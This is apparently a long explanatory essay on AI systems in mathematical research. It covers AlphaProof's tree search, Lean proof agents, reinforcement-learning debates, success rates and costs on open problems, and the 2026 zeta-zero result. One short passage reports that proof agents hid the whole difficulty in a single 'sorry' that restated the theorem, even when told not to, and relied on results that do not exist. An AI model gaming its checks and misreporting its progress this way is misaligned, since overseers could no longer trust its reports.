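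Tactics also differ from chess moves because nobody can list them all. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem that for every whole number n, there is a larger prime. A useful first tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Every prime up to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of these primes leaves a remainder of 1, and p must be larger than n. This tactic contains the main idea of Euclid's proof, and the network has to write it because the rules of the game don't provide it.

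AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. It reads the proof state as text and produces two outputs:

- a list of tactics to try, each with a probability
- an estimate of how many steps remain in the longest unfinished branch of the proof.

The tree search works much like AlphaZero's. At each state, the program follows the tactic with the highest value of Q + cπ√N/(n + 1) (slightly simplified here). Q is close to 1 if the tactic seems to nearly finish the proof and close to 0 if a long way seems to remain. π is the probability the network gives the tactic, N is the number of tries the search has made at that state, n is the number of those tries that used the tactic, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. A tactic with Q = 0.4, π = 0.6 and n = 80 scores 0.47, while a less promising one with Q = 0.2, π = 0.2 and n = 5 scores 0.53, so the search tries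 the second one next. When the search reaches a new state, the network proposes tactics, Lean discards any that don't work, and the program merges those that lead to the same state.

Training began with about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, followed by 300,000 examples of single steps from human proofs in Lean's library. The main stage used *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a reward for success. AlphaZero could generate its own games from a single starting position, but a prover needs a different statement for each attempt, and people had written far too few in Lean. The researchers therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into 80 million statements, often producing several versions of the same problem.

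Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement worth trying to prove or disprove, and AlphaProof attempted both. It worked mostly on statements it had solved in some recent attempts but not all, and learned only from the attempts that succeeded. This stage took 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI processors), and the translation took another 100,000.

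Training greatly reduced the amount of search needed. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous statements, then writes variants of the most promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands of statements. A copy of the network trains on these and the original problem. It can then work up to the original by solving easier versions first, as George Pólya recommended to human problem solvers.

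| Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The IMO problems exclude geometry. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.)

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with solving problems that tree search could not. The figures support this only weakly, because the last row also uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second. Extending tree search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10 to 12 percentage points. If it had continued to improve at the same rate, another factor of 1,000 would have added about 12 points on the IMO problems and 14 on the Putnam problems. Training on variants added 15 and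 17. This is a clear advantage only if tree search would have levelled off with more computation, which it may well have.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two or three days of training on variants of the problem. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini first generated 500 guesses at each answer. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong guesses on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

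### Drafting an argument and checking it in Lean

A general language model can also plan a whole proof before filling in the details. Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a model can write an outline that Lean will accept as consistent and then work on the gaps. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built several agents that do this. The simplest one repeats a short loop:

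1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the theorem and edits the outline.
2. Lean checks the edit and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next edit.
3. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and a new session starts from there.
4. When no gaps remain, a separate program checks that the agent has not altered the theorem or added an assumption.

Many copies of this agent can run side by side, without communicating, until one succeeds. The most elaborate agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared population of outlines to develop further, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Lean can't determine which of two incomplete outlines is better, so a cheaper language model ranks them by clarity, plausibility and novelty, and the program converts the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The ranking model is instructed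 to penalise outlines that rely on "brute force" computation.

An attempt at Erdős problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. The agent guessed that they don't and drafted a proof. AlphaProof proved most of the missing steps but failed on the central one, which the agent then described as "too monolithic" and broke into smaller steps. Some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4, and the sums leave gaps near those powers. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining steps in under three minutes.

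Here the language model broke the problems into parts, and the tree search did the more routine work. The elaborate agent solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. AlphaProof's tree search solved none of those nine on its own. The simplest agent also solved none of them when the researchers replaced its model with a smaller one.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the simplest agent solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of them, including problem 125, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison favours the elaborate agent because the researchers chose the nine problems by running that agent on all 353, so the test could not show whether the simple agent would have solved any of the other 344. Tsoukalas and colleagues had picked the elaborate design because simple loops were doing badly on competition problems at the time, and they attribute the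 change to better language models and Lean's feedback.

Later results suggest the same. *OEIS Open* describes an agent with little more than a command line, a text editor, a display of its remaining budget, Lean and some mathematical software. Using newer models, it resolved 22–30% of a set of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, whereas the elaborate agent had proved 9%. Because the models differ as well as the designs, the improvement shows only that a better model can more than make up for a simpler design, not that the elaborate design is harmful. Tree search is still used, though. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists among recent Lean agents, combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search and reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO.

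When Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best outlines for unsolved problems, they often found that the whole difficulty had been left in a single "sorry", in a step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agent did this even when instructed not to. Other outlines relied on results that were supposedly in the literature but did not exist. Lean prevents such outlines from passing as proofs, but it can't fill in the missing steps.

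### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning has also become a standard way to train general language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. One view is that the model learns to solve problems that were previously beyond it, and another is that it only learns to find in one attempt what it would already have found in a few hundred.

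*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. It measured *pass@k*, another name for coverage after k attempts (the share of problems solved at least once), with k up to the hundreds and sometimes beyond.

A made-up example with two problems, A and B, shows why k matters:

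| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model's success rate on a single attempt eight times as high. But with 256 attempts, the original model is the better choice, because it will almost certainly solve A and will probably solve B.

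Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems than its trained version did. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 steadily fell.

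The checking program looks only at the final answer, so lucky guesses could explain some of this. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set of school mathematics questions. Each model had answered 25 of these problems. The original model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Guessing can't account for that result, and it is even less likely in programming, where a solution must pass a series of tests.

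Their other evidence is weaker. They used *perplexity* to measure how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token, on average, a probability of one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model could already produce such reasoning. But this test used only two problems, and perplexity is an average over the whole text. If the original model gave one token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A crucial step that the original model would almost never produce could therefore have little effect on the perplexity.

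The way such training works helps explain the result. GRPO, a common method, gives each attempt a score of (r − m)/s, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of r across a group of attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight are correct, they each get +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts will produce eight failures more than 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues tried 32 attempts instead of eight, which helped slightly, but the original model still did better in the end.

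*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traced the losses to problems of this kind, which the original model rarely solves and whose solutions seldom turn up in training. (RLVR stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".) Training on other problems then makes those solutions rarer still. In a study with 3,000 problems, keeping the model close to its original behaviour on the problems at risk preserved those solutions, so at least some of the damage is avoidable.

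*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers who dispute the broader conclusion. Some argue that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning if researchers judge the whole solution and not just the answer. Others argue that longer and more carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

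Cai and colleagues also had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the problems just within or just beyond its reach, then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these before starting reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. A few solutions from a stronger model can therefore help a lot, but this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the new ideas may have come from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

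AlphaProof is harder to reconcile with the sceptical view. It had no stronger prover to copy during training, yet the final network reached results that earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Several things may explain the difference. AlphaProof's tree search finds proofs that the network would rarely write in a single attempt, which gives it more successful proofs to learn from. The network is rewarded only for complete proofs checked in Lean, and its 80 million training statements provide many intermediate steps between easy and hard problems. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters and learned from much smaller sets of problems, without tree search.

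The two sides also use "ability" differently. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts, so "the original model could have found it" is meaningful only when k, the number of attempts, is practical. If training raises the chance of success from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, we can reasonably say it has saved some attempts. But if the chance was 1 in 10^20 before training, nobody could have made enough attempts, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

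### When is "brute force" the wrong name?

The share of the search space that a program examines is not enough to classify its search. FunSearch tried a few million programs in a space of 10^1975 sets, which is a negligible share, but a program that picks a few million sets at random and then stops examines just as little. The program for the eight queens puzzle visits only about one position for every two million arrangements, yet its search is exhaustive.

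It is better to compare how many attempts a search needs with its guide and without it. Suppose a proof has ten steps and there are 1,000 plausible tactics at each. A blind search would need about 10^30 attempts. If a network gives the right tactic a probability of one third at every step, the search needs only about 59,000. Finding one proof among 10^30 means halving the possibilities about 100 times. The network accounts for 84 of those halvings and the repeated attempts for 16, so "brute force" would be a poor description of this search, even though 59,000 attempts may look like a lot. The term would fit if repeated attempts accounted for most of the halvings. Any exact cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but half is a reasonable one.

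How much guidance narrows a search depends on what counts as the blind search. In the Equational Theories Project, trying every operation of the form ax + by was brute force within that family. But compared with a search through all possible operations, nearly all of the narrowing came from the person who chose the family.

Training complicates the count further. AlphaProof's network guides the search well because of 80,000 TPU-days of trial and error, much as the searchless chess network depended on years of calculation by Stockfish. That training serves every problem the network will ever attempt, so counting it all toward one proof would be misleading. But the days spent on variants of a single IMO problem should be counted as part of the search for its proof.

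For most open problems, nobody can work out how long a blind search would take, but researchers can test how much the model matters by changing it and keeping the rest of the search the same. When Tsoukalas and colleagues put a smaller model into their simplest agent, it went from solving all nine problems to solving none, so the search loop alone could not account for the original result. By contrast, the term "brute force" fits fairly well for a problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, where the aim was to improve on a published bound of 1.50992. A model that cost 15 to 30 times less per token needed only about twice as many calls, and the cheapest way to beat the bound was to run that model many times, for a few dollars in all.

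## How often does AI solve the open problems it is given, and at what cost?

One cheap success is weak evidence of how well AI solves open problems in general, unless we also know how often the same system failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the famous AI results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. To calculate a success rate, we also need the number of problems attempted, but Epoch AI complains that the companies with the most impressive results have disclosed little about their experiments.

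The table gives the main figures. The OEIS is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database that also records conjectures.

| Date | System and problems | Attempted | Solved | Cost | Checked by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind's Aletheia, Erdős problems | about 700 | 4 (0.6%) | – | mathematicians |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI internal model, First Proof challenge | 10 | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | – | mathematicians |
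| May 2026 | Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 (2.5%) | a few hundred dollars a problem | Lean |
| May 2026 | The same agent, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 (8.9%) | a few hundred dollars a problem | Lean |
| Aug 2026 | Newer models in *OEIS Open*, same conjectures | 492 | 22–30% | fixed budget | Lean |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, early version of Astra | undisclosed (rumour: about 500) | 10 published | $2,000 each at most, failures excluded | Lean |
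| Oct 2026 | OpenAI internal model | about 4,000 | 372 (9.3%), some only in part | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean for 42% at release |

DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia solved four of them autonomously, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). One was problem 1051, from 1980, which is to determine whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if the numbers in it grow fast enough.

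### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI developers a challenge called First Proof, with ten problems from their own research. They had already found short proofs but had not published them, so no model could look up the answers. First Proof is therefore a good test of reasoning but a poor guide to how well AI does on open problems, because nobody knows in advance whether an open problem has a short proof.

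OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, OpenAI judged at least five of them likely to be correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2, but no longer did after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. When the organisers tested AI models themselves, the models offered a proof of every problem, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

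OpenAI's five out of ten doesn't measure how often a single model succeeds on its own. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of several proofs. The model was also still in training as it solved problems 9 and 10, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that, so the total combines the work of several versions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate. A system with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76% could plausibly solve five of them.

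### Ten results in August 2026

The next release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents results on problems that really were open, with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. An early version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced the arguments. People wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then proved each result in Lean.

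The ten include the first proof that non-sofic groups exist (groups that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate), a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about operator algebras, and solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. Some of the others are partial results, such as improved bounds for sphere packing, error-correcting codes and arithmetic circuits.

OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000" in total, at the prices of its Sol model. Read literally, this covers all ten problems, or about $200 each. Willison, a software developer and blogger, took it to mean under $2,000 for each problem. Both amounts are tiny compared with research budgets, but neither includes the write-up, the Lean proofs or the problems the model failed to solve.

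OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried. The only figure in circulation is a rumour that the team tried "something like 500 problems", which the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026) repeated in *OpenAI, updated* without knowing how much of an insider the source was. Ten out of 500 is 2%. Even if the 500 is right, the true rate could be higher, because OpenAI described the ten as a selection, and a commenter on the blog had heard that the company had plenty of unreleased results.

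eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used his company's public Claude Fable model to reproduce about half of OpenAI's ten results in less than 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. This makes it unlikely that the successes were mostly flukes. It doesn't help estimate a success rate on open problems, because OpenAI chose these ten from the ones its own model could solve.

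### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, with each group covering one problem or a family of related problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis was an exception.

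Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) sorted the 372 results into overlapping categories in *On mass-produced math*. The last column assumes exactly 4,000 attempts.

| | Number | Share of 372 results | Share of 4,000 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
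| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The success rate is therefore about 9% if partial results count and about 6% if they don't. Only slightly more than a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are the kind of answer that a blind search is best suited to find.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day of releasing them because of a sign error in one, which also invalidated a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch explains in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Together the withdrawals and repairs affected only about 2% of the papers, but four days is a short time to check 722 of them. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, the complexity theorist Lance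 Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

OpenAI kept adding Lean code, and 290 results had some by 12 November. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the blog's example of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. OpenAI claims in its paper to prove the conjecture in full, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code does not confirm the full proof. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but counting Lean files as verified solutions gives too high a number.

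Leech and colleagues note that the successes include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Since OpenAI can't have tried more than 500 of those, it got results on at least 18% of the ones it tried, compared with 7–8% of the other problems it tried. The ranking is an AI's opinion, some of the 90 may be partial results, and OpenAI may have made more attempts at famous problems. Still, if the model could solve only neglected problems, its success rate should have been lower on the important ones.

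### Counting the failures in the cost

Leech and colleagues use OpenAI's figure of three hours to estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes project a month earlier had cost millions. But their estimate covers only the successful runs. The average cost of a solution, failures included, is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If OpenAI's failed attempts used as much computation as its successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

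By the same calculation, if Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent spent $300 on every problem, it spent about $3,400 for each OEIS conjecture it proved and about $12,000 for each Erdős problem it solved. These estimates are rough and may be too low, because a successful run can stop early while a failed run uses its whole budget.

For comparison, *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that writes Lean proofs with an open-weight model. The service spent $0.17 per problem on a set of Putnam competition problems, counting failed attempts. Those problems all have known solutions, so the difference gives some idea of how much more open problems cost. Lean checking took 9% of the service's running time, and generating text with the model took 86%. None of these figures includes the time experts spend reading proofs, which could easily be worth more than $1,000 for a long paper.

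### Problems with the count

In the best-known miscount, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced on social media in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found the solutions in papers that were already published. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, as Shein (2026) recalls in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an article about the unit distance problem.

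The mistake was easy to make, because Bloom's site marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on these searches, write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were marked open. One of the missing solutions was in a 1970s paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title too general to help much in a search. Finding such papers is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can solve problems nobody has solved. Checking a proof in Lean establishes that it is valid, but not that it is new.

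A misstated problem can also be easier than the intended one. Sawhney and Sellke mention a misprint in Erdős problem 1041. Translating problems into Lean creates more opportunities for such errors. *OEIS Open* argues that the risk is relatively low for its conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas statements in other fields rest on long chains of definitions.

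Flawed problem statements can also lower the success rate. Epoch AI has another benchmark of open problems, in which a program tests the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch estimates 10–40% of these problems are unsolvable. If a quarter of the problems on a list had no solution, a 9% success rate on the whole list would be 12% on the solvable problems. Lean benchmarks largely avoid this, since a model given a false conjecture can prove its negation instead.

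The choice of problems probably matters more than any of these errors. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open OEIS conjectures and had Gemini pick 500 that were interesting but not famous, and that were "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". Eight dropped out for technical reasons. The agent then proved 44 of the remaining 492, which is 9% of the selected conjectures but only 1.7% of the original collection. It would presumably have solved some of the conjectures it never tried, so its true rate for the whole collection is above 1.7%. The agent tried all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time, with no such selection by difficulty.

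### What do 2% and 9% imply?

A model with a 2% success rate would solve about 13 of the 652 open problems in Bloom's list, and one with a 9% rate would solve about 59. Both rates support a modest form of the claim that many open problems are easy, because even a small share of the thousands of open problems is a large number. Neither rate shows that a typical open problem is easy, since even in October about ten out of every eleven problems produced no result.

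That doesn't prove the other ten are hard, either. A low success rate could mean that the model has a small chance on every problem, or that it nearly always solves a few and never solves the rest. These two extremes lead to very different predictions about further attempts. Suppose that a model has made one independent attempt at each problem:

| Solved with one attempt each | After 10 attempts each, if the chance is equal for all problems | After 50 attempts each, if the chance is equal | After any number, if the rest are impossible |
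| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 2% |
| 9% | 61% | 99% | 9% |

Massive search would solve most open problems only if the true figures were close to those in the middle columns. Problem 1196 is closer to the last column, since eight of ten repeat runs solved it, but one solved problem is not enough evidence to decide the question. Running OpenAI's model another ten times on each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve would be more informative. If this produced hundreds of new solutions, the first failures were largely bad luck.

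The October results also came from a different kind of parallel search than the one in the original argument. OpenAI mostly tried thousands of different problems rather than setting thousands of agents to work on one. Each successful problem usually had one agent working on it, and keeping only what worked picked out the easy problems on the list.

Success rates have risen fast. The rate for Erdős problems went from 0.6% in December 2025 to 2.5% in May 2026, although the two lists and methods differed. The 9% in October comes from a third collection, so the three figures don't form a reliable trend. The OEIS conjectures allow a fairer comparison because the problems stayed the same, and the rate for them rose from 9% in May to 22–30% in August. The newer models might have seen the 44 earlier proofs, but even 22% is about 108 conjectures, so they must have solved at least 64 others.

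Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 hard Erdős problems before the October release, so nobody could have picked the problems afterwards to make AI look good. By 29 October, 17 of them (25%) had been solved. That total covers everyone who tried, and nobody knows how many attempts it took, so 25% isn't a success rate for any one model.

Because the solve rate rose so quickly, any single rate is also limited evidence about the problems themselves. The OEIS conjectures did not become easier between May and August. Whether a problem is easy for a machine depends on the model and the budget, so a list of problems that AI failed to solve may be out of date a few months later.

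## Were the major AI proofs of 2026 found by brute force?

Success rates and costs don't show how the systems reached their solutions. For four of the most famous results of 2026, the people or companies involved have published at least a partial account of the search. The searches varied enormously in size.

| Result | Month | Known size of the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | May | not disclosed |
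| At least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on one line | August | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 agents; 31 million tokens |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" | September | about 10,000 agents for 88 hours; 130 billion tokens |
| The Riemann hypothesis | November | one mathematician and Claude, over about six weeks |

The Navier–Stokes search used about 4,000 times as many tokens as the work on the zeta function. But as far as the published accounts show, none of the four results came from trying many candidates with little idea of which were promising. The stage closest to brute force was Claude's first 650 ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, which produced nothing.

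### The unit distance problem

A square grid with well-chosen spacing has many pairs of points exactly one unit apart. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has only four others at distance 1, but sixteen at distance √65. There are sixteen because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all those pairs one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better than a grid of this kind.

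The points of a grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, so even this construction uses a little algebraic number theory. The OpenAI model's argument uses much more. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that it involves infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number systems, each containing the one before. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that such towers exist. The counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the true growth rate is still unknown.

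None of these tools was new, though their use on this problem seems to be. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted pointed out that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need entirely new insights.

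Still, class field towers appear nowhere in a question about points in the plane, so the counterexample seems to be creative in McCarthy's sense.

It is harder to say how much trial and error came first, because OpenAI released a 125-page document of the model's reasoning but not the amount of computation it used. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who wrote part of a companion paper, thinks AI systems have an advantage beyond being able to try every known method. He says they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. That describes pursuing one difficult approach at length rather than trying a great many.

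### Claude's bound on the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros are the inputs where it equals zero. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line called the *critical line*. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line, and in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

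Claude was trying to prove the whole hypothesis at the time. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas of its own, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and this time one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote detailed briefs for them. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

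Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* sorts the 60 subagents by what they turned out to contribute:

| Contribution | Subagents |
| --- | --- |
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Tried to make progress on the hypothesis without success | 30 |
| Supplied useful material or produced other results | 13 |
| Checked arguments | 13 |
| Wrote the paper or reviewed the literature | 2 |

Sumner's interruption stopped two of the 30 unsuccessful attempts before they started. The other 28 used approaches from many parts of mathematics and physics, and either failed or ended up with a statement at least as hard to prove as the Riemann hypothesis.

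One failure turned out to be useful. A subagent called R4 had been working with the *Weil form*, an expression that mathematicians can calculate from either the primes or the zeros. It can be split into positive and negative squares, like x² + y² − z². Each zero on the critical line contributes one positive square. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair contributes one positive square and one negative square. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when there are no negative squares.

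R4 had found negative values in a related calculation and treated them as an obstacle. About twelve hours later, Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed using the negative values. If the primes could limit the number of negative squares, they would also limit the number of zeros off the line. The coordinator gave this task to a new subagent, E2.

### What subagent E2 did

E2 started at 21:29 UTC on 3 August and worked for just over three and a half hours without internet access. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces its notes and messages. E2 read for seven minutes, produced no visible output for 32 minutes, and then began to write. By 22:18 it had concluded that the plan in its brief would not work. Every zero that anyone has computed is on the critical line, so there are no negative squares in any range a computer can reach. "There is nothing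 to fit," E2 wrote. R4's negative values had come from a different mathematical object.

At 22:31 E2 wrote a test script with an extra column for a lower bound on the number of *positive* squares, calculated from the primes. The record doesn't show whether E2 already had a use for this column. At 23:48, after writing almost nothing for about 37 minutes, E2 wrote out a new argument based on counting positive squares.

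Suppose a range contains N zeros, with *a* on the line and *b* pairs off it, so N = *a* + 2*b*. The number of positive squares, P, is at most *a* + *b*, because each pair supplies only one. Therefore *a* is at least 2P − N. With 100 zeros and at least 75 positive squares, for example, at least 50 of the zeros must be on the line.

To find a lower limit for P, E2 used a standard inequality. Each square has a number called an eigenvalue, which is negative for a negative square. If the eigenvalues add up to a positive number, the number of positive ones is at least the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 2 give 16/6, or about 2.7, so at least three must be positive. Both sums can be calculated from primes alone. For zeros high up the line, E2 showed that this lower limit approaches three quarters of N, so at least half of all the zeros are on the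 line. A numerical test at a height of about a million gave 0.757, close to the predicted 0.750.

The agent then listed the ways the result might be wrong, beginning with "Too strong to be new". The coordinator also had doubts, telling Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong", and assigned three more subagents to look for errors in different steps. They found one real gap in the write-up and a way to repair it. One of them also recognised E2's calculation with primes as a version of a theorem published in 2024 by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh.

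Sumner next wrote "Push it to ⅔". The coordinator briefed a second agent, E2-pairs, and again steered it away from the answer. The coordinator mentioned in the brief that (m − 1)² is never negative, but dismissed this fact as too weak. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had applied it to whole numbers, as part of an argument that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. E2-pairs first ran numerical experiments, which contradicted a premise of its brief. It then proved, in five lines, an inequality that applies the same fact to eigenvalues, which need not be whole numbers. An error stopped the agent before it could apply the inequality to the zeros, but the coordinator noticed the unfinished file and restarted it. Another subagent had worked out a better choice of test functions, which raised the final figure from 66.7% to 67.2%.

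James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

E2's task came out of R4's failure, and E2-pairs built on E2's result, so the successful agents were not just luckier at the same attempt as everyone else. The many failures therefore do not mean that the search succeeded by sheer numbers. According to Anthropic, neither argument used anything from the first session, whose ideas served mainly as a list of things not to repeat. In both cases the coordinator chose a good object to study but recommended the wrong way to use it, and the subagent corrected the mistake.

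The evidence has gaps, however. Claude wrote the account of the campaign without human editing, and the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning. E2 may have considered and rejected many other ideas in the 37 minutes before it changed direction.

### Navier–Stokes

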